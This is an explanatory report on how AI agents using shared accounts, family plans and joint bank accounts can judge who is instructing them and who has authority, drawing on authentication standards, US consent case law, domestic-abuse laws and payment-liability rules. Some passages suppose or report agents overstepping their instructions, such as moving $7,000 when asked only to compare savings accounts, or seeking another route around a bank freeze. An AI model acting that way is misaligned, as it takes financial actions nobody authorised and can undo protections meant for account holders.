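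But the first field identifies the account holder, who may not be the person giving the instruction. The same paper gives the example of a finance chief's agent that answers in a shared channel. The agent has the chief's access to company data, but colleagues without that access can read its replies. Even a token with every detail correct can fail to prevent this, because it doesn't record who else is in the channel. Ana would have the same problem if she added her agent to a family group chat and Ben asked it what she had spent on his birthday present.

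Another OpenID standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets someone approve a request on a different device from the one where it began. Suppose Ben asks an agent on the tablet to pay a bill from Ana's own bank account. The agent's software sends the bank a request that identifies Ana as the customer. The bank contacts the device she has registered, usually her phone, and can show a short message there about the payment. The software receives a token only if she approves.

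CIBA fits shared accounts better than the other methods because the person who makes a request need not be the person who approves it. Ben can start a request, and Ana decides on her phone whether to approve it. Her approval is also new and covers one particular action, whereas an ordinary OAuth token relies on an earlier approval for a whole category of actions. However, the bank doesn't know who was holding the phone it contacted.

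| Method | What it proves about the account | What it proves about the agent | What it proves about the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed or stored password | The password is correct | Nothing, unless the agent identifies itself | Someone typed or stored the password |
| 1Password approval | The password manager holds a working login | 1Password can tell which agent asked, but the platform can't | Someone was able to open the password manager |
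| OAuth token | The account granted certain permissions | Which software received them | Someone approved the list, perhaps months ago |
| "On behalf of" token | Which account the action is for | Which agent is acting | Nothing beyond the earlier login |
| CIBA | Which account approved this request | Which software sent it | Someone holding the registered device approved it just now |

### Ben picks up Ana's phone

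Suppose Ana leaves her phone unlocked, and Ben types a message to her agent asking it to forward her sister's latest emails to his address.

Every credential is genuine. Ana herself logged in to her mail service, connected the agent and allowed it to send email. If the token names both her account and her agent, the mail service will record that Ana's agent forwarded the emails on her behalf. Any confirmation prompt will appear on the phone Ben is holding, so the agent would have to check who has the phone at that moment. Three kinds of check might do this.

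If the agent asks for **a fresh fingerprint or face scan** before it forwards the emails, Ben will fail the scan. Phones commonly offer the passcode when a scan fails, but the developer can set the app to require the scan. If the app accepts the passcode and Ben knows it, the check doesn't stop him. Pew's survey suggests that this will be common among couples.

Requiring the scan is safer but may not be enough. On many phones, someone who knows the passcode can register another fingerprint or face. If Ben has done this, perhaps with Ana's agreement so that he could answer calls while she was driving, the phone will accept his scan too. An app can guard against this by asking for the account password again whenever the registered fingerprints or faces change, unless Ben also knows that password.

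**A voice profile** is a stored sample of the owner's voice, which some assistants compare with the voice giving a command. This could detect Ben if he spoke, even if he knew the passcode, but he can avoid the check by typing. To prevent that, the agent would have to refuse sensitive requests that are typed, which would be a nuisance for Ana whenever she was on a train or in a meeting. Voice recognition also makes mistakes, particularly with relatives who sound alike, and a recording or an AI copy of Ana's voice might pass the check.

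If the approval request goes to another device, such as Ana's watch or her laptop at work, she finds out what is happening and can refuse. Ben's knowledge of her phone's passcode doesn't help him unless the other device is within his reach and opens with the same code. But if the phone on the table is also the device registered for approvals, CIBA will deliver the request to Ben. A one-time code sent by text would also reach him there, and sending the request to the family tablet is hardly better.

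A password manager with its own lock would stop Ben from getting the agent into new accounts, as long as the phone's passcode couldn't open it. It wouldn't protect the mailbox, because the agent is already logged in there.

Approval on another device also better handles the opposite mistake, blocking someone who has permission. While cooking, Ana might ask Ben to pick up her phone and have her agent forward him her sister's emails about the weekend plans. A face scan would reject Ben even though he has Ana's permission, whereas a message on her watch would let her approve the request.

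## Who has the say over a family plan or a shared device?

Even if Ana's agent could always tell who was holding her phone, it would still need to know what that person is entitled to decide. On a family plan or shared device, this depends on more than the name on the account. One person may pay for a phone line, another may manage its settings, and a third may carry the phone.

### Paying, managing and using

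Verizon, one of the largest US phone carriers, gives each person on a shared plan one of three roles. The owner is responsible for the bill and can see and manage every line. The owner can also appoint managers, who can do almost everything the owner can. According to Verizon's *Update Account Managers*, managers can't change the account's PIN or choose other managers. Everyone else is a member and can look up only their own device, usage and plan.

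People in all three roles can make payments. If Ana is a member, she can't see Ben's usage even if she pays the phone bill every month. A manager can see Ana's usage without ever having paid anything.

Apple and Google let relatives share purchases and subscriptions through family groups. Each group has one adult in charge, whom Apple calls the organizer and Google calls the family manager.

| | Verizon | Apple Family Sharing | Google family group |
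|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | Owner, then managers | Organizer | Family manager |
| Pays | Owner | Organizer, for shared purchases | The family payment method, for purchases made with it |
| Sees usage or purchases | Owner and managers, for every line | Everyone, except for items the buyer hides | Everyone, for items in the Family Library |
| Sees an adult's location | People the adult chooses | People the adult chooses | People the adult chooses |
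| Sees a child's location | Guardians and anyone they allow | Depends on settings that a parent can lock | Parents |
| Can remove people | Owner and managers | Organizer | Family manager |

Sharing a payment method can reveal more than people expect. If the organizer turns on Purchase Sharing, Apple charges the family's purchases to the organizer, according to Apple's *Family Sharing & Privacy*. Apple's *How Family Sharing works* explains that everyone in the group also gets access to the apps, films and books the others buy. If Ana buys a book about divorce and doesn't hide it, Ben may find it on his own device. Apfelpatient, a blog about Apple products, reports that since iOS 26.4 adults in the group can use their own payment method.

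The person in charge of a Google family group can remove another adult without asking. Google emails people who are removed, and they keep their own accounts but can no longer use the Family Library or the family payment method. Google also sends an email when someone gains or loses a parent's powers, according to its *Add a parent to your family group*. If an agent removed Ana while tidying up the group for Ben, she would at least get an email.

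Control over location sharing depends heavily on whether the platform treats someone as an adult or a child. In the Verizon Family app, adults choose who can see their location, although Verizon may keep sharing an estimated location for up to seven days after an adult turns off sharing on the phone. For a child, a guardian consents. If the child turns off location sharing or deletes the app, Verizon continues to share an estimated location from its network. It also shows guardians the time and length of ordinary calls. Both continue until a guardian deletes the child's profile.

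The label can be wrong about the person. According to an earlier version of Verizon's instructions, the app gave each new line a role based on its role in the phone plan, so an account member automatically became a "Dependent". Ana would have started as Ben's dependent unless he had made her a manager. Verizon now calls this role "Child", and its current policy describes guardians choosing which lines get it. But an agent that finds an old label can't assume anyone checked the user's age.

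### Parents and other representatives

Parents can decide many things for a child that one adult can't decide for another. ChatGPT's parental controls give parents some of this authority. OpenAI introduced the controls in September 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025).

Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the parent can then set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, or switch off features such as voice and image generation. The parent can't read the teenager's conversations. If trained reviewers find signs of a serious risk, such as self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parent of the type of concern, but it doesn't send a transcript.

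A person can have the power to manage something without the power to see it. For example, a parent can turn off ChatGPT's health feature, which deletes any health data the teenager has connected, but can't look at that data first.

The teenager can end the link at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent when this happens. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. Each teenager can link to only one parent. If Ana and Ben had a 15-year-old daughter and Ben linked his account to hers, Ana would have no parental controls.

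Parents can also change some of these settings by asking ChatGPT, which shows them the change and waits for them to select "Allow" or "Deny". A teenager can ask which settings apply but can't change them. This works as long as the daughter can't get hold of Ben's unlocked phone.

Having parental controls also doesn't mean that a parent may use the child's login. If Ben gave an agent his daughter's password and asked for a summary of her chats, he would get information that OpenAI keeps from parents. Whether a parent may do this kind of thing depends on the child's age and local law. Ben might be entitled to do something similar with a six-year-old's tablet, but it is much less clear with a 15-year-old.

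Some adults also have a representative who can decide for them. A court can appoint a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs, and people can choose a representative by signing a power of attorney. The representative's authority depends on what the court order or document covers. If Ana's father has given her power of attorney over his finances, Ana can have her AI agent pay his electricity bill, but she can't use the document to make medical decisions for him.

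A power of attorney may not let a representative read someone's email. Most US states have adopted some version of a model law called the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under this law, a power of attorney gives a representative a right to the contents of someone's messages only if the document expressly mentions them.

Some powers of attorney take effect only when the person becomes unable to make decisions. While Ana's father can still make them, he can overrule her or cancel the power of attorney, and it ends when he dies. An agent can read the document's scope from a scan but can't tell from it whether he has since cancelled the power of attorney.

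### When people who share a home disagree

Ben is not Ana's parent or guardian, so neither role can settle a disagreement between them. US courts have dealt with a similar problem when police searched a home that two people shared. The Fourth Amendment usually requires police to have a warrant unless someone entitled to consent lets them in. These rulings bind police and do not decide what partners may do to each other. But an agent is in a similar position to an officer at the door, because both are outsiders who must judge from appearances who can give them access.

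In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), police arrested a man outside the house where he lived, and the woman who shared his bedroom let them search it. The Supreme Court held that one person's consent can be valid against an absent person if both have "common authority" over the place. This authority comes from using and controlling the place together, not from owning it. By the same reasoning, Ana and Ben could each let someone use the family tablet, whoever bought it, but the contract for Ana's line would not entitle Ben to let someone look through her phone.

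In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), a woman told police that Edward Rodriguez had beaten her, called his apartment "our" apartment and opened the door with a key. She had moved out weeks earlier and taken the key without his knowledge, so she had no authority to let them in. The Supreme Court held that the search could still be lawful if the officers reasonably believed she did. Lawyers call this apparent authority, meaning authority that a reasonable outsider would infer from the circumstances, whether or not it exists.

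The Court also warned that officers have to find out more if the circumstances would make a reasonable person doubt such a claim. An agent that opens a mailbox with Ana's name at the top has a reason to doubt that it belongs to Ben. A reasonable mistake excuses the person who made it, but it doesn't mean that Rodriguez agreed to the search.

In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a wife invited police to search the family home while her husband stood there and refused. The Court ruled that the police could not use her consent against him. It reasoned that a visitor would be unlikely to walk in if one resident said "come in" and another said "stay out".

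Eight years later, in *Fernandez v. California*, a man told police to stay out, but they arrested him on suspicion of assaulting the woman he lived with. About an hour after the arrest, they came back and she let them search. The Court upheld the search because he was no longer there to object. The majority worried that if his objection still counted after he was gone, she would be unable to invite police into her own home, and nobody would know when the objection expired.

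Agents should not copy the *Fernandez* rule. If Ana tells an agent not to forward her email and then leaves for work, she hasn't changed her mind. The agent can easily save her instruction, and she can withdraw it at any time. But one person's objection can stop the other from doing something they are entitled to do, which is a real difficulty that *Fernandez* identifies. It matters more for a joint bank account than for Ana's own mailbox.

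*Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), a federal appeals court case, is closest to the problem of the tablet. Notra Trulock and the woman he lived with shared a computer, but each had password-protected files and she didn't know his password. She consented to an FBI search. The court said she could let the agents search the computer but not Trulock's protected files, which it compared to a locked footlocker in a shared room. (The agents still escaped liability, because the law had been unclear at the time.)

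If Ana had a separate profile on the tablet with a passcode Ben didn't know, his right to use the tablet would clearly not extend to that profile. Her mailbox has no such lock, so *Trulock* helps her less, but the case doesn't mean that everything without a lock is shared. Sandi Lazette's Gmail account was also open on her old BlackBerry, and the judge in her case did not treat this as consent.

### Laws that override the account holder

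A phone carrier normally follows the account holder's instructions, even about a line that someone else uses. This can help an abusive partner commit technology-facilitated abuse, which means monitoring, controlling or harassing someone through devices and accounts. Some recent US laws therefore let the everyday user override the account holder.

The US *Safe Connections Act of 2022* lets survivors of domestic violence and related crimes leave a shared phone plan. The survivor has to state that she uses the line and provide evidence of the abuse, such as a police report or a signed statement from a social worker. The law doesn't require a conviction. Within two business days, the carrier has to separate her line from the plan, or the abuser's line if she prefers. It can't require the account holder's approval, charge a fee or refuse because of unpaid bills. She then pays for her own line.

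The detailed rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took effect on 15 July 2024, according to JSI's *Safe Connections Act*. They require carriers to check that the survivor uses the line, even if her name isn't on the contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Processing of separation of lines from a shared mobile service contract* also requires carriers to lock the account against other cancellations and number transfers while they handle the request. If Ben were the abuser and told an agent to cancel Ana's line while the account was locked, the carrier would have to refuse.

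The protection depends partly on secrecy. The carrier must tell the survivor when it plans to notify the account holder, and must not tell him that she has asked to move her number to another company. AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) says AT&T alerts the holder when it separates the line but does not contact him before then. The rules also let the survivor choose how the carrier contacts her. If Ben has an agent that summarizes the household's email, a message sent to the wrong address could reveal her plans to him.

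Cars raise the same problem, because the person who set up a car's app can often see where the car is. Supporters of California's Senate Bill 1394 told legislators that carmakers routinely refused survivors' requests to cut off an abuser's access, according to The Markup's *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (2024). The bill became law in 2024. Carmakers now have to end someone's remote access within two business days, without requiring the account holder's approval, if the person asking provides the vehicle's identification number and proof of legal possession, such as the title or a court order.

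Unlike the phone law, this one requires no evidence of abuse. A court order giving one person the car takes priority over a title in both names, but without one, either joint owner, including an abuser, could apparently use the law to cut off the other.

The law also requires a way for drivers to turn off location access from inside the car, without a password and without alerting the account holder. Carmakers were supposed to start providing this on 1 July 2026. The day before, the governor signed a bill delaying the requirement after carmakers called it unworkable, according to CalMatters' *Tech devices in California's new cars create thorny political issues* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 719* sets these deadlines:

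- Cars from model year 2027 or earlier must have the feature by 1 July 2027, unless this is technologically infeasible.
- Cars from model years 2028 to 2030 must get it as soon as practicable after sale, with the same exception.
- All cars the law covers must have it from model year 2031.

CalMatters columnist Dan Walters concluded that nobody can say when, if ever, cars will have the feature. That seems fair for older cars but not for those from 2031 on, because the law has no exception for them.

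Besides the delay, survivors may lose protection for heavier vehicles, because the law now covers only those with a maximum loaded weight under 6,001 pounds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026) reports the bill's author as saying that it removed no safety requirements. It describes the weight limit as an exemption for commercial vehicles, but many family SUVs and pickups are also over the limit. The limit also appears to apply to the requests to cut off remote access that carmakers were already handling.

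A separate California law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025), covers other connected devices, such as cameras, thermostats and tablets. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. A survivor can ask a company to end an abuser's access to a device or its account. Within two business days, the company has to do so or explain how to reset the device without a password, and it must not notify the abuser. The law exempts companies covered by the car law, so it probably doesn't help someone whose car is too heavy for the car law to apply.

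Of the three laws, Senate Bill 50 requires the most proof. The survivor must provide evidence of abuse and show that the device is exclusively in her legal possession or control. Ana could not show this for the family tablet while she and Ben both used it, unless a court had awarded it to her.

### What an agent can learn from the account

An agent can't ask for police reports before every errand, but most accounts contain some information about the people who use them.

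| Sign | What it suggests | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Role label, such as "owner" or "child" | What the platform lets this person do | The person's age, who pays, or what the people involved have agreed |
| Name on a profile or line | Who probably uses it | Who typed the name, or who is giving the agent instructions |
| Recovery address | Who can reset the password | Whether that person should be able to |
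| Names on messages in the inbox | Whose mailbox it probably is | Whether anyone else may read it |

An agent should not treat someone as an account's owner just because they are its recovery contact. A parent who set up a teenager's first email account may still be the recovery contact ten years later, and an abusive partner may have added a recovery address to get back into the account.

An agent can usually learn enough about whose email account it is in from the address at the top of the page or the "To" line of one message. The messages themselves are probably the best evidence of who uses the account from day to day, but an agent that reads them to find out has already done part of the harm it was trying to avoid.

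These signs are most useful when they disagree. If the requester says "my email" and the address at the top is Ana's, the agent has a reason to check. Agreement proves less, since someone else may be using a phone Ana left on the table.

### Ana's line on Ben's plan

Suppose Ben logs in to his carrier's website and asks an agent to look after the family plan. The page lists him as the owner and Ana as a member, next to a line called "Ana's phone". The agent can reasonably conclude that Ben is responsible for the bill and that someone else uses that line.

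If Ben asks for a cheaper plan with the same coverage and allowances, he is entitled to decide. Because of his role, the carrier would also let him have the agent suspend Ana's line, but she would lose her calls, her texts and any codes her bank sends her. The agent can't infer from his role that she knows about the suspension.

Ben might instead ask whom Ana has been calling. He pays for the calls, but that doesn't mean he should see every number. In the Safe Connections Act, Congress told the FCC to consider keeping calls to domestic violence hotlines out of the logs that customers can see. Without such a rule, an abusive account holder could learn from the phone bill that his partner was looking for help.

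If Ben asks where Ana is, the agent can check her label in the carrier's family app. If the label is "Member", Ana can choose for herself who sees her location. If it is "Child" but her profile's birth date shows she is 38, the label is wrong, and Ben had no authority as a parent to consent for her. She may or may not have agreed to the tracking herself.

Ana's own agent can do much less with the plan. As a member, she can check her usage and make a payment, but she would normally need Ben's cooperation to take her number to another carrier, even if she has used it for years and given it to everyone she knows.

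The request that could harm Ana most may look like routine maintenance. If Ben asks the agent to move her number to an old phone of his, he will receive her one-time codes and may be able to use them to get into her email and bank account. The carrier lets him move the number because the line is on his contract, but that contract gives him no authority over her other accounts.

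## What may one holder of a joint bank account tell an agent to do?

Ana has little control over a phone plan in Ben's name, but she and Ben hold their bank account jointly. If Ben tells an agent to move money out of it, it matters whether the bank is allowed to pay on his order alone, how much of the money is his, and whether Ana has agreed to what he is using it for. The bank may be allowed to pay even if the money is Ana's and she would have refused.

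### When the bank will pay

When a couple, Ana and Ben, open a joint account, they tell the bank whose orders to follow. The bank can act on an order from either of them alone if they choose "either may sign", but needs an order from each of them if they choose "both must sign". Everyday accounts usually let either person sign, since a debit card would be of little use if both had to approve every purchase.

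US law gives banks little reason to question one holder's request. Many states have adopted parts of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that covers joint accounts as well as inheritance. In Maine, for example, a bank may pay any of the holders on request, according to the Maine Legislature's *§6-222. Payment on multiple-party account*. Under the Maine Legislature's *§6-226. Discharge*, a payment that follows the account's terms frees the bank from later claims, even if the money belonged to the other holder. The bank also doesn't have to ask where a deposit came from or what a payment is for, according to Justia's *Authority of financial institution*.

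On a "both must sign" account, an agent with Ben's login could prepare a payment, but Ana would have to approve it from her own login. This protects her only if the two approvals come from two people. If Ben's password manager also holds Ana's banking login, his agent could give both approvals.

Couples who want to give one holder only limited access may not be able to. *Joint Bank Accounts* (Weisbord and Sterk, 2026) recounts a 1931 Ohio case in which a physically infirm man wanted his wife to withdraw money only on his behalf. The bank refused because checking her withdrawals would be too much trouble. Software could now easily apply some limits, such as requiring both holders to approve payments above $1,000, but it still couldn't determine whether a withdrawal was for the husband.

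The rules change if the holders are in dispute. Suppose Ana writes to the bank and asks it to stop paying on Ben's orders. In Maine, the bank may then refuse payments without liability, and it loses its legal protection if it keeps paying after it has had time to act. In California, only a court order ends the bank's protection, according to Public.Law's *Probate Code section 5405*. JPMorgan Chase's agreement, which Weisbord and Sterk examined, gives each holder "complete control over all of the funds". It also allows, but doesn't require, the bank to block the account if one holder objects to the other's transactions. British banks commonly freeze a joint account or require both holders' approval once they learn of a dispute.

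A freeze stops Ben from emptying the account, but it can also stop the rent and leave Ana without cash. An agent that Ben asked last month to pay the bills may see only a failed payment. If it then looks for another way to get the money out, it could undo the protection Ana asked for.

### Whose money is it?

Under the Maine Legislature's *§6-211. Ownership during lifetime*, an account belongs to its holders in proportion to their net contributions. Ben's net contribution is what he has paid in, minus what he has taken out for himself, adjusted for his share of interest and fees. If the holders are married, the law presumes equal contributions "in the absence of proof otherwise". Clear and convincing evidence of a different intent overrides the calculation.

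Weisbord and Sterk list 27 states and Washington, D.C., as following the net contribution rule, though the details vary. Utah's older wording, in Justia's *75-6-103. Ownership during lifetime* (2023), includes the rule for joint accounts but no presumption for spouses. A minority of states start from joint tenancy, a form of shared ownership that courts developed for land.

Suppose Ana has paid $6,000 into a joint account and Ben $4,000, and neither has withdrawn anything. Ben tells an agent to move $7,000 to an account in his own name. If the joint account is "either may sign", the bank can make the transfer, but some of that money may be Ana's.

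| Rule | Ben's share of the $10,000 | Ana's money in the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Net contribution, with proof of the deposits | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Net contribution, married, no proof | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Net contribution, unmarried, no proof | No fixed answer | A court would have to decide |
| Equal shares, as New York presumes | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Free withdrawal, as in Wisconsin | Whatever he withdraws | None |

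Being married doesn't by itself raise Ben's share to $5,000. If bank statements prove how much he and Ana each paid in, his share is $4,000 whether or not they are married.

English courts have no such formula and ask what the couple intended when they opened the account. In *Re Bishop* (1965), a judge held that if spouses open a joint account without limiting its purpose, each can generally draw on it for their own benefit and keep what they buy in their own name. On that basis, Ben might owe Ana nothing for the $7,000, although a divorce court could still divide the couple's property differently. If Ben and Ana were unmarried, a court might more readily presume that Ana still owned what she had paid in.

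An agent that can read the statements could calculate each holder's share under the American rule in seconds, but it might get the wrong answer because the statements don't show how withdrawn money was spent. If Ben withdraws $7,000 and spends $3,000 of it on Ana's dentist, that $3,000 counts against her share, not his, so he has taken nothing of hers.

The calculation also gets harder each year as salaries go in and payments for rent and groceries go out. Weisbord and Sterk describe an Ohio case about a couple who had been married for nearly thirty years when the husband moved money from their joint brokerage accounts into accounts that benefited his children. The wife's side needed an accounting expert to trace the contributions, an expense few couples could justify in a dispute over $3,000. The jury found that the husband had taken more than his share and put the wife's loss at $255,354.

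Ana might have trouble recovering the money even if the sums were clear. The official comment on the Uniform Probate Code leaves excessive withdrawals to each state's general law. Weisbord and Sterk find this perplexing, because such withdrawals are among the most common disputes between living co-holders. California, however, has a specific rule. Public.Law's *Probate Code section 5301* gives the other holder a share of any "excess withdrawal", which FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code* defines as the amount above the person's own net contribution just before the withdrawal. Under this rule, Ana would own the extra $3,000.

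In many other states, she could sue Ben for taking her property. Criminal charges are less likely, because prosecutors tend to avoid cases where both people deposited money.

### What did the other holder agree to?

Even if Ben spends only his own $4,000, he may be breaking an agreement with Ana, such as one to save everything in the account for a house. Conversely, Ana might be happy for him to spend $7,000 on a car they will both use, although $3,000 of it is hers.

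People also add someone to an account just to get help with their banking. If Ana's father put her name on his account so that she could pay his bills, the bank would let her withdraw all the money, but he wouldn't have given it to her. In a 2023 Ohio case that Weisbord and Sterk discuss, an elderly couple had added a woman to their account only so that she could help with their finances and pay medical bills. The court held her liable for more than $83,000 in wrongful withdrawals.

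In another Ohio case, *State v. Woodburn* (2019), a daughter had withdrawn money from an account she held jointly with her mother. The court overturned her conviction for taking property without consent, because her mother had agreed that she could make withdrawals, but it upheld her conviction for going beyond the scope of that consent. An agent acting for the daughter could have helped her commit a crime even with a valid login and instructions from a named account holder.

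Names can also remain on an account long after a relationship ends. In *McDaniels v. Rutter* (2021), a Pennsylvania man had added his girlfriend to his account, and they broke up three years later. Nine years after that, he deposited a $700,000 inheritance into the same account, then moved it out. She claimed half, but the court ruled against her under the net contribution rule. Until he moved the money, an agent working for either of them would have seen two co-holders and a large balance.

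Bank paperwork rarely records the history behind a joint account. Weisbord and Sterk sent testers to open joint accounts at six banks in three states. Every bank had them sign on a computer screen, and four didn't give them a copy of what they had signed. None of the documents the testers received explained the holders' rights against each other, beyond saying that either could withdraw money. No bank asked whose money was going into the account. So an agent that reads the whole agreement will probably learn what the bank may do but not what Ana and Ben have agreed.

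### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose Ben asks an agent to compare savings accounts, and the agent moves $7,000 into one of them. In the United States, Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments, limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorized transfers. But the rule has an exception for people the consumer has given access to the account.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, this exclusion makes the consumer "fully liable" when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority given.

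For example, if Ana gives Ben the debit card for her own account to buy groceries and he buys himself a bicycle, her bank doesn't have to refund her. If he secretly copies her PIN from a note she keeps with the card, she hasn't given it to him. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* say that carelessness like hers doesn't increase a consumer's liability.

It is less clear how the exception applies to an AI agent. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organization, which doesn't seem to include software. A bank could argue either that the customer gave the login to the agent's maker, which is an organization, or that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the transfer. The customer would probably bear the loss either way. The customer's best reply may be that nobody can authorize a transfer they never asked for, but the commentary on relatives and co-workers suggests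 otherwise.

The CFPB's answers on unauthorized transfers date from 2021, before personal agents came into wide use. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, warned that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. In its press release, the association mentioned possible gaps in the law but said the paper did not call for immediate regulation. Banks have a financial interest in holding consumers liable, though this reading seems to fit the existing rule.

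The Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, was less definite when a congressman asked about payments by agents. Its representative said regulators and Congress should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorized to make, and who the consumer is in that situation, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster.

Customers do have some protection. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, a 2025 article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, says that when a customer disputes a transfer as unauthorized, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized it. The CFPB says that a bank can't use a contract to take away customers' rights under the law. It also treats a transfer as unauthorized if a criminal steals the customer's login by hacking a company that holds it, then uses it to send money. A customer whose agent was hijacked would therefore have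 a stronger case than one whose agent misunderstood a request.

Ana could lose money this way even if she never used an agent. The bank would probably treat the transfer as authorized, because Ben gave the agent access and the bank was entitled to pay on his order. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer lets "the consumer" tell the bank that someone's access has ended, but it doesn't say whether Ana can do this for access that Ben gave.

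In UK law, the first question is whether the payer consented to the transaction. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank normally has to refund a payment the customer didn't authorize, and showing that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone misused their card or login. EU law is similar, with a limit of €50.

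Ben would therefore have a better argument in London that he agreed to a comparison of savings accounts, not a transfer. But a customer who is grossly negligent with a login can lose the whole amount, and a bank might say that typing a password into an agent it hasn't approved is gross negligence.

### Why banks are blocking agents

Banks are wary of agents partly because it is unclear who pays for mistakes. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank also warned customers that authorizing such agents could transfer liability. Dimon said he was worried about "rogue agents", perhaps thousands of them, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. A spokeswoman said it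 wasn't safe for third parties to collect customers' banking credentials and log in for them.

Agents can still read some JPMorgan data, such as balances, through approved connections, but they can't send money or pay bills. Citigroup also allows only limited read-only access, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Bank of America is working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorizes any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

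There is little public evidence of losses so far. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says some agents reportedly tried to do things their users hadn't asked for, but found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. A banking industry source also cautioned that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorized if the customer chose to share the login. But banks don't need to wait for a large loss before restricting a new kind of access, especially when nobody has settled who would pay for one.

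Those who want customers to be free to delegate argue that banks also have a commercial motive for restricting outside agents. Many customers leave cash in accounts that pay little interest, and an agent could move it somewhere better. Apollo's chief economist was among those who identified this as a threat to banks' cheap deposits. JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts customers' cash flow and moves their money to earn more. If only the bank's own tool is allowed to do this, customers may never learn that another bank pays more.

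In August, before JPMorgan's announcement, the American Fintech Council (2026) backed Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT (Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer) Act. The council asked Congress for a clear and lasting federal framework for agents in financial services.

A system in the UK and EU meets some of both sides' concerns. Licensed companies can start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent, and banks can't refuse them merely because they are competitors. For most online payments, the customer must also approve the particular amount and recipient. An agent could use such a service without holding the customer's bank password.

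But none of these measures would protect Ana from Ben. If the bank asks a human to approve the $7,000 transfer, Ben can approve it. If the bank blocks his agent, he can log in and move the money himself. Blocking agents does protect both holders from an agent's mistakes. To protect one holder from the other, the bank would have to involve them both.

### When one partner uses the account for control

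Weisbord and Sterk cite research that found couples who pool their finances tend to be happier in their relationships. But a joint account can help someone commit economic abuse, which UK law defines as behaviour that substantially harms a person's ability to get, use or keep money or other property. An abusive partner might empty the account, question every purchase, or run up an overdraft that the bank can collect from either holder.

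Economic abuse is common. In a 2017 paper, Kutin, Russell and Reid analysed an Australian government survey of 17,050 adults and found that 15.7% of women and 7.1% of men had experienced economic abuse by a partner at some point. Adams and colleagues reported in 2008 that 99% of 103 women who had used US domestic abuse services had experienced it. Those women had already sought help, so the second figure can't be generalised to couples overall. Neither figure measures how often the abuser used a joint account.

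The evidence on how joint accounts are used for economic abuse comes mostly from interviews. Supriya Singh's *Domestic Economic Abuse* (2021) draws on interviews with about thirty women in Australia. It describes how a joint account, which many couples see as a sign of togetherness, can become a means of control when one partner decides who may use the money. The interviews can show how the abuse works, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

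Some Australian work has focused on the accounts themselves. Catherine Fitzpatrick's *Designed to Disrupt* (2022) urged banks to consider how an abuser might misuse each product and to say in their terms that financial abuse is unacceptable. Australia's Banking Code of Practice lets one holder ask the bank to require every holder's approval for future withdrawals. That would stop Ben from taking the savings, but he could also refuse to approve the money Ana needs for rent.

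Agents could make it much easier for an abuser to monitor a partner's spending. Ben can already read the statement, but an agent could tell him within minutes whenever Ana buys a train ticket or pays a lawyer. The agent would need only read access, which the banks regard as the safer option.

An agent also shouldn't treat every large withdrawal as abuse. If Ben is abusive, Ana may need to move her share of the savings on the day she leaves, and an agent that asked Ben to approve the transfer would warn him. The agent might not be able to distinguish her request from his request for the $7,000.

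## Who agreed to a setting, and does the agreement count?

Suppose Ben asks his agent to check the settings on the family's phones, and it finds that Ana's phone is sharing her location with him. The setting doesn't show who turned sharing on, whether Ana knew about it, or whether she could have refused.

Even if Ana turned it on herself, she may have done so before a solo hike and then forgotten, or done so because Ben wouldn't speak to her until she did. If Ben pressured her, even a record of every tap on her phone would show that Ana made the choice.

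### What makes consent valid?

Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. Ben normally has a duty not to track Ana's movements. If her consent is invalid, he still has that duty, even though she said yes.

Philosophers worked out the conditions for valid consent mainly for medicine, but Dougherty means the central claims to apply elsewhere too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, which Nir Eyal revised in 2025, describes consent as protecting a person's "private sphere" as well as her body, at least against substantial intrusions. Being able to follow someone's movements all day seems substantial enough, while getting a single text saying "I'm at the station" does not.

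The person consenting needs the capacity to decide. In many Western countries, the law presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, according to Hawkins and Charland's *Decision-Making Capacity* (2020), and an agent can reasonably presume that Ana can make decisions about her phone. A young child or someone with advanced dementia may need a parent or other representative to decide. People can also lose capacity for a few hours. In one of Dougherty's examples, a physician gives a patient a sedative that makes him less concerned about risks, and the patient then agrees to an operation. Ben would be doing much the same thing if he got Ana drunk and then had her turn on location sharing.

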